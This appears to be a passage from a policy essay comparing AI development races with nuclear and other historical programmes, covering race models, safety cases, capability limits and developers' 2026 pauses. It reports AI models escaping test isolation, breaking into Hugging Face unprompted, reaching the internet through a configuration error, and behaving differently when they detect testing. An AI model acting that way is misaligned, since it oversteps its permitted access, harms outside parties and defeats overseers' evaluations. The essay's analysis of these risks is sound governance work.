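*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues that combines an arms race with a race for patents. As in the earlier model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. But in this one, investing in safety can also increase the risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

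### Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that does most mental tasks at least as well as highly competent people. Supporters of racing fear that AGI could soon lead to superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities, and that whoever had superintelligence first could dominate the world.

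Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a safety argument for racing that June. He feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. He also thought that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make its AI safe, and could negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. The race model partly supports him, since a leader who is far enough ahead can take every precaution without losing the race.

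But the lead may not last. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, and Ord concludes, in Hatz's summary, that even security as tight as at Los Alamos would leave rivals close behind. A country that postponed its safety work until it was about to build superintelligence would then have little time for it. Negotiating from strength also has a poor precedent in the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like an attempt to preserve the American lead.

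Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give three reasons against racing:

- The United States might lose.
- A race could start a war, because a country that feared falling behind for good might attack its rival's data centres, or let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons to save time.
- Whoever wins might lose control of the AI, because racing takes time and money away from safety research.

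They are less sure about a deliberate attack than about the other dangers. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The third danger weakens the case for racing the most, since a country gains nothing by being first to build something it cannot control.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman called racing self-defeating in their 2024 paper, *The Manhattan Trap*. Rendall and colleagues cite them for the risk of attack and for the warning that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued in 2025 that racing would increase secrecy and leave less time for safety work. They later co-wrote the *Triple Risk* paper, so it and their 2025 paper should not count as independent support.

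Much depends on whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that people associated with the United States created almost all of the race narrative. They add that Washington has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. Belfield's history of mistaken races is a reason to take their doubts seriously. But a secret programme would leave few public signs, and the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb sooner than American experts expected. American officials could also create the race they fear if China responds to what they say.

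Even rivals can share safety methods. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share ways of controlling AI too, because nobody benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. But according to research by Ding, cited by Hatz, sharing complicated safety technology takes close cooperation and a lot of trust, since each side risks revealing secrets.

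### Where AI differs from the bomb

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that a bomb is a weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Governments also disagree about the dangers of AI, whereas after Hiroshima nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it provides a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, offers cautionary examples of plans that failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but not to copy nuclear institutions.

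**Private companies are building AI.** Governments ordered the atomic bomb, the nuclear tests and the Moon landings, but AI companies answer to investors. In August 2026, both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Unlike wartime urgency, pressure from investors does not end when a war does. But it is easier to apply the law to a company than to a weapons programme. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how it meets the requirements of California's frontier AI law and a European code of practice. Private companies also generally lack the legal protection that defeated the downwinders' lawsuit.

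**Software is easy to copy.** The Army could ground the B-26, but nobody can recall an AI model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. Inspectors would also find software harder to track than uranium. Hatz describes proposals to control the advanced chips that AI needs, much as treaties control nuclear materials. Chips are easier to count than programs and come from few suppliers, but they are not radioactive, so hidden chips are harder to detect than hidden nuclear material. Chip controls also cannot help once someone has released the weights. Software is easier to handle than a bomb in one respect, because a company can offer a model to a few users first and watch what happens, as regulators did with new vaccines.

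**Unlike plutonium, AI systems can act on their own.** In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems can also often tell when they are being tested, and that some behave differently when they can. A model that passes a test may therefore behave differently afterwards, whereas a rubber ring in a cold chamber behaves as it would in a rocket at the same temperature.

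For this reason, tests just before release come too late for some dangers. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, points out that a model can do harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. If the company has kept the model secret, it exposes the public to a risk without their knowledge or consent, as happened to Hanford's neighbours.

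**Delaying AI would postpone its benefits.** In this respect AI resembles the vaccines more than the bomb, because waiting to test a bomb in peacetime deprived nobody of a medicine. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues that AI already helps find treatments and that building smarter AI is "imperative". Any decision about whether to wait should take these delayed benefits into account.

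A made-up example gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a new model would prevent 100,000 deaths a year. A six-week delay would then cost about 11,500 lives:

100,000 × 6 ÷ 52 ≈ 11,500

With about 8.3 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of killing everyone by more than 1.4 in a million:

11,500 ÷ 8,300,000,000 ≈ 0.0000014

Even large benefits can therefore justify only a very small added risk of extinction. But a delay is worthwhile only if it reduces that risk. A six-week delay would save no one if nobody used the time to check anything, and a delay could increase the danger if it let a more careless rival finish first.

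### No physics to calculate from

AI researchers have no agreed theory from which to derive a safety factor like the one for igniting the atmosphere. The physicist Max Tegmark has nevertheless called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligent system.

Any such number would mostly measure doubt about the safety argument, as Compton's own figure did. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Publishing estimates could still be useful. If one company said 1% and another 20%, outsiders could ask why. A government could also set a limit before it knew which company would fail to meet it. Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors have warned that officials in a race might accept a risk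 of 10% or more of losing control. Even 10% is about 33,000 times the risk Compton reportedly considered acceptable.

Measuring an AI system's capability is difficult too. In their November essay, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improve. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese article based on TechCrunch's coverage, reports that OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not fully capture what a model gains from reasoning step by step. By contrast, weapons engineers could set a limit of four pounds of TNT because everyone measured explosions the same way.

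Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers use the word "safety" without its engineering meaning. Engineers use a safety case to show, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular job in a particular setting. Society should decide beforehand how safe is enough. Under one common standard, for example, the most critical safety functions may fail at most once in every 10,000 times they are needed. AI developers, by contrast, set their own targets and promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability or defining the term.

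Khlaaf and Myers West are right about the missing numbers, and OpenAI has partly conceded the point. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing their most advanced training runs. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing in dismissing worries about AI acting on its own as speculative, since OpenAI's models broke into another company the year after they wrote.

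### What AI developers did in 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's written policy committed it to pausing development at that threshold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such halting conditions among the features developers' policies share.

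OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The company admitted that it had not monitored all the training in which models used tools. It then extended its monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

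OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a research model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The article summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, which also says the company held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it met safety standards. Models must now pass one safety review before employees can use them outside research and another before public release. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, although no accident had prompted it to, according to 凤凰网.

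These pauses are evidence against the pattern of haste. NASA and the Navy changed their practices after people had died, while OpenAI stopped work after computer break-ins. But its two training pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and it had launched Astra by 11 September, five weeks after identifying the danger. A short pause can be enough if the company uses it to answer the question that prompted it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote on X that what matters is having enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not the length of the delay.

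OpenAI was also rewriting its safety policy that August, while it prepared to release Astra. Most of the old version dated from 2023, and the new one may well be stricter. But the company was changing its limits when it already knew which model they would apply to, as officials did before the Trinity test. Axios also reports that several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left.

Outsiders are gaining some influence. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups of outside assessors. The evaluators can publish their findings, although the companies can remove some confidential information. This is an improvement on the secrecy at Los Alamos, but the evaluators still have less power than the three offices under SUBSAFE, each of which can stop work.

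California sued OpenAI in November, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, alleging at least 80 incidents in which the company's AI agents escaped their test environments. A court has yet to decide whether the safeguards were inadequate. The state wants an order requiring better safeguards, so the case could still change how OpenAI works. By contrast, most of the downwinders had to sue long after the fallout from nuclear tests had come down.

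The White House has chosen voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work without a common standard to apply. Still, the deadlines show more interest in safety than Rendall and colleagues saw in the Trump administration in October.

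The table compares the companies' conduct with the seven patterns from the historical cases.

| Pattern | Signs of haste | Signs of caution |
|---|---|---|
| Outside date | Pressure from investors and rivals | Training pauses and delayed releases |
| Speed and safety together | Companies set and apply most of their own rules | Outside evaluators, with auditors to follow |
| Secrecy | Companies can use powerful models before the public knows about them | Published accounts of incidents |
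| Burden on objectors | Full safety cases are still an aspiration | OpenAI requires a safety review before each stage |
| Late limits | OpenAI rewrote its policy as it prepared to release Astra | The old policy had set a threshold for pausing |
| People with no say | Agents broke into another company's systems | California's lawsuit |
| Outlived the emergency | The race has no agreed end | Too early to judge |

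The developers therefore show signs of nearly every pattern, but they have also taken precautions that most of the hurried programmes lacked. Some of these are only months old, and most depend on the companies choosing to continue them.

In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that in September Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, though agreement looked difficult. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for a law to slow the most advanced AI, and OpenAI says it wants mandatory national safety rules. A law would directly address the problem in the race model, because no company would fall behind its domestic rivals by obeying it. The FDA's two-month rule for COVID-19 vaccines worked this way. But the FDA could count the days since each volunteer's last dose, and AI regulators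 would first need something they could measure as reliably.
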